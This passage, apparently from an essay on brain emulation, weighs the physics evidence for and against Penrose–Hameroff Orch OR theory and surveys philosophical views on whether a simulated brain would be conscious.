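| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | An electrical disturbance in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
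| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulins with slightly displaced nuclei | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with ordered water and gel | Tubulins with slightly displaced nuclei | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Needed for Orch OR, original version | 20 billion tubulins | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Needed for Orch OR, 2014 version | Far more tubulins | About 10⁻⁷ |

The 2014 version requires less time before collapse because it attributes the 40-cycle rhythm to interference between much faster vibrations. For example, two vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second produce a beat 40 times a second. But a faster collapse needs more mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a collapse within 10⁻⁸ seconds would involve about a billion neurons.

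The correction for distance also has a weakness. In the 2014 version, the nuclei shift because electrons move by about a nanometre. Passing ions respond to electric charge, so the electrons' nanometre seems a better value for s than the width of a nucleus. Using it would shorten the 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds by a factor of about 400,000, to less than a billionth of a second. That is too short even for the newer version, unless something shields the electrons very well.

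Other physicists have taken positions between the two sides. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark had not ruled out every quantum theory of the brain. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) confirms his result for neurons. For microtubules, it finds that his limit may not hold if the effects of past disturbances last much longer in their surroundings than in ordinary water. Quantum effects therefore remain possible there, but the paper does not show that any occur.

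*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) points out that the published estimates differ by twelve orders of magnitude because they depend on disputed assumptions about the molecules. More calculations are unlikely to resolve the disagreement without measurements in living neurons. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a March 2026 review, found no experimental support for long-lived microtubule superpositions at body temperature.

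The physicist Matthew Fisher avoids much of the problem by proposing that brains use the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which are much better isolated from their surroundings than electric charges. He estimated that these spins could keep their quantum states for about a second in solution and for about a day inside one type of calcium phosphate cluster. If he is right, emulation might require a quantum computer. But nuclear spins obey ordinary quantum mechanics, so his theory gives no reason to think that brains are uncomputable.

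### The underground search for collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi independently proposed the same collapse-time formula as Penrose. He also worked out a full account of how collapse happens, in which collapse constantly gives particles tiny random pushes. Charged particles that move this way emit radiation, which physicists can look for with detectors.

The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads each particle's mass. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. One natural choice for R₀, based on Penrose's ideas, is the distance over which a nucleus's position is uncertain. For the germanium crystal in the experiment, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

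Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. They expected their detector to record

1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / R₀³

events from collapse, with R₀ in metres. The natural choice of R₀ therefore predicts about 144,000 events. In 62 days they counted 576, compared with 506 that they expected from known radioactivity. R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the natural value.

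In October 2026, members of the same team clarified the result in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026). They report that data from the XENONnT dark-matter detector have since raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Together, the searches exclude Diósi's standard account with any smaller R₀, but they leave open larger values and versions in which the random pushes contain little high-frequency noise. Penrose's collapse-time formula is still untested, because it doesn't predict radiation unless combined with an account like Diósi's.

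The limits still pose a problem for Orch OR. If R₀ is larger, collapse is slower unless the brain puts more mass in superposition. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) discusses a calculation that combines Orch OR with Diósi's account. In that calculation, collapse within 25 milliseconds would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins, spread over more than four million times as many neurons as a human brain has.

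McQueen agrees that this version has been ruled out but notes that nobody had advocated it. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous and works backwards in time, so the particle was always close to where it ends up and never receives a sudden push. That would avoid the radiation, but Penrose has not supplied the mathematics for this.

A direct test would put a fairly heavy object in superposition and time its collapse. Penrose and others proposed using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. In 2021 the heaviest molecules in comparable experiments were still tens of billions of times lighter.

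Even a successful test would not show that brains are uncomputable. In Diósi's account the collapses are random, so a program can simulate them. To support Penrose, physicists would have to find that the results of collapse follow a non-random rule that no computer can calculate.

### Light, anaesthetics and eight rats

Supporters of Orch OR also point to experiments on microtubules. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews work on tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. In large microtubule networks, tens of thousands of tryptophans can emit light cooperatively, a quantum effect called superradiance. Most of the evidence comes from material outside living brains.

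Energy from light also travels between tryptophans, over about 6.6 nanometres. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. The effect is real, but even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres. Orch OR needs one superposition to cover billions of tubulins in thousands of neurons.

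Ma and Wang mention that the energy persists for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. That sounds close to what the newer version of the theory requires, but a molecule can keep absorbed energy after its superposition has gone. The experiments also don't show nuclei in two places at once, the condition that should cause gravitational collapse.

The best-known animal experiment is by Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave eight male rats a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, then measured how long the rats took to stop righting themselves under the anaesthetic isoflurane. On average, this took 69 seconds longer than before the drug (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016), with seven of the eight rats taking longer.

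Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the delay may reflect tolerance to isoflurane rather than an effect of the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay. But when they left out eight outlying sessions, the confidence interval for the delay fell to 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might account for nearly all of it. Four rats that did not receive the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, although over about 70 days.

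Ma and Wang report that a later mouse study using different microtubule drugs broadly replicated the effect, so microtubules may play some part in anaesthesia. Any such role need not involve quantum physics, since microtubules also carry supplies that synapses need. Khan and colleagues accept that ordinary theories could explain their results.

| Evidence | Quantum effects | Consciousness | Non-computability |
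|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative light emission | Supports them in isolated microtubules | No direct evidence | None |
| Anaesthetics shorten energy travel | Supports them over a few nanometres | Suggestive, because anaesthetics remove consciousness | None |
| Microtubule drug delays anaesthesia | Does not test them | Some support for a role of microtubules | None |
| Underground radiation searches | Exclude some accounts of collapse | Exclude some versions of Orch OR | None |

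Some supporters of the theory now treat its uncomputable part as optional. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, a 2025 defence, separates that part from the broader claim that consciousness depends on quantum collapse. If the broader claim were true and the collapses were random, emulation could still be possible, perhaps on a quantum computer.

### What if a simulated brain would not be conscious?

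Many people doubt that a computer could be conscious for reasons unrelated to microtubules. John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person gives perfect answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that brains have causal powers a program lacks. On this view, a simulated brain need not have experiences, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

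The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. On this view, consciousness depends on a machine's wiring rather than the program it runs. Supporters argue that a conventional computer would therefore have almost no consciousness, even while simulating a human brain in detail.

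The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Brains constantly regulate the body to help keep it alive, and Seth thinks feelings may be rooted in this regulation and in the metabolism of cells. A simulation can represent metabolism, but it does not have to take in energy and repair itself to keep existing.

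In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave normally throughout and insist that nothing had changed. It seems unlikely that consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade away while the person noticed nothing. He writes that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and he thinks consciousness is more like computing than like wetness.

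This argument is appealing but not conclusive, since a person might be mistaken about their own fading experience. It also can't be used to refute Penrose, because it depends on the replacement devices being possible. Chalmers acknowledges that no program could copy a neuron whose responses were uncomputable.

The latest date concerns only behaviour, so it does not depend on who is right. Searle's room gives perfect answers, so his thought experiment assumes that a system without understanding could behave as though it understood. Under integrated information theory, one machine could likewise behave exactly like another without sharing its consciousness.

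Seth's view comes closest to undermining the bound, because he doubts that what a brain does can be separated cleanly from what it is made of. If he is right, a model that leaves out metabolism might behave wrongly as well as lack feelings. Metabolism would then be a necessary biological detail, which modellers can try to add. Sandberg and Bostrom's finer levels already include some of this chemistry.

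### What would make consciousness an obstacle?

Consciousness limits what an emulation can do only if it affects behaviour in a way the emulation cannot reproduce. People speak and move by contracting muscles, which contract when motor neurons fire, so consciousness can affect behaviour only by influencing when some neurons fire. To use consciousness as an objection to the latest date, someone would have to show that neurons in conscious brains fire differently from what an accurate physical model predicts, by more than random noise can explain. As with any appeal to uncomputability, they would also have to show that people need this difference to reach ordinary human ability and that no computable approximation is good enough.

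Hameroff and Penrose offer a possible example of such a difference, citing recordings in which the voltage at which cortical neurons fire varied more from spike to spike in living animals than in isolated tissue. They suggest that an unknown factor, perhaps consciousness, was affecting the neurons. But a neuron in a living brain receives thousands of changing inputs, and its threshold depends on its recent activity. A sceptic would have to measure these influences, include them in a model and find that the model still failed to explain the variation. Repeating the test under anaesthesia could show whether the unexplained variation disappeared with consciousness, although anaesthetics also change neurons in many ordinary ways.

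Showing that the difference is uncomputable would be much harder, and no finite list of unexplained spikes would be enough. The best evidence would be a precise physical theory that passed many other tests and whose equations no computer could solve. Penrose hopes a future theory of quantum gravity will be such a theory, but nobody has written one down.

If consciousness turned out to affect neurons according to a computable rule, modellers could add that rule to the emulation, though finding it might take decades.
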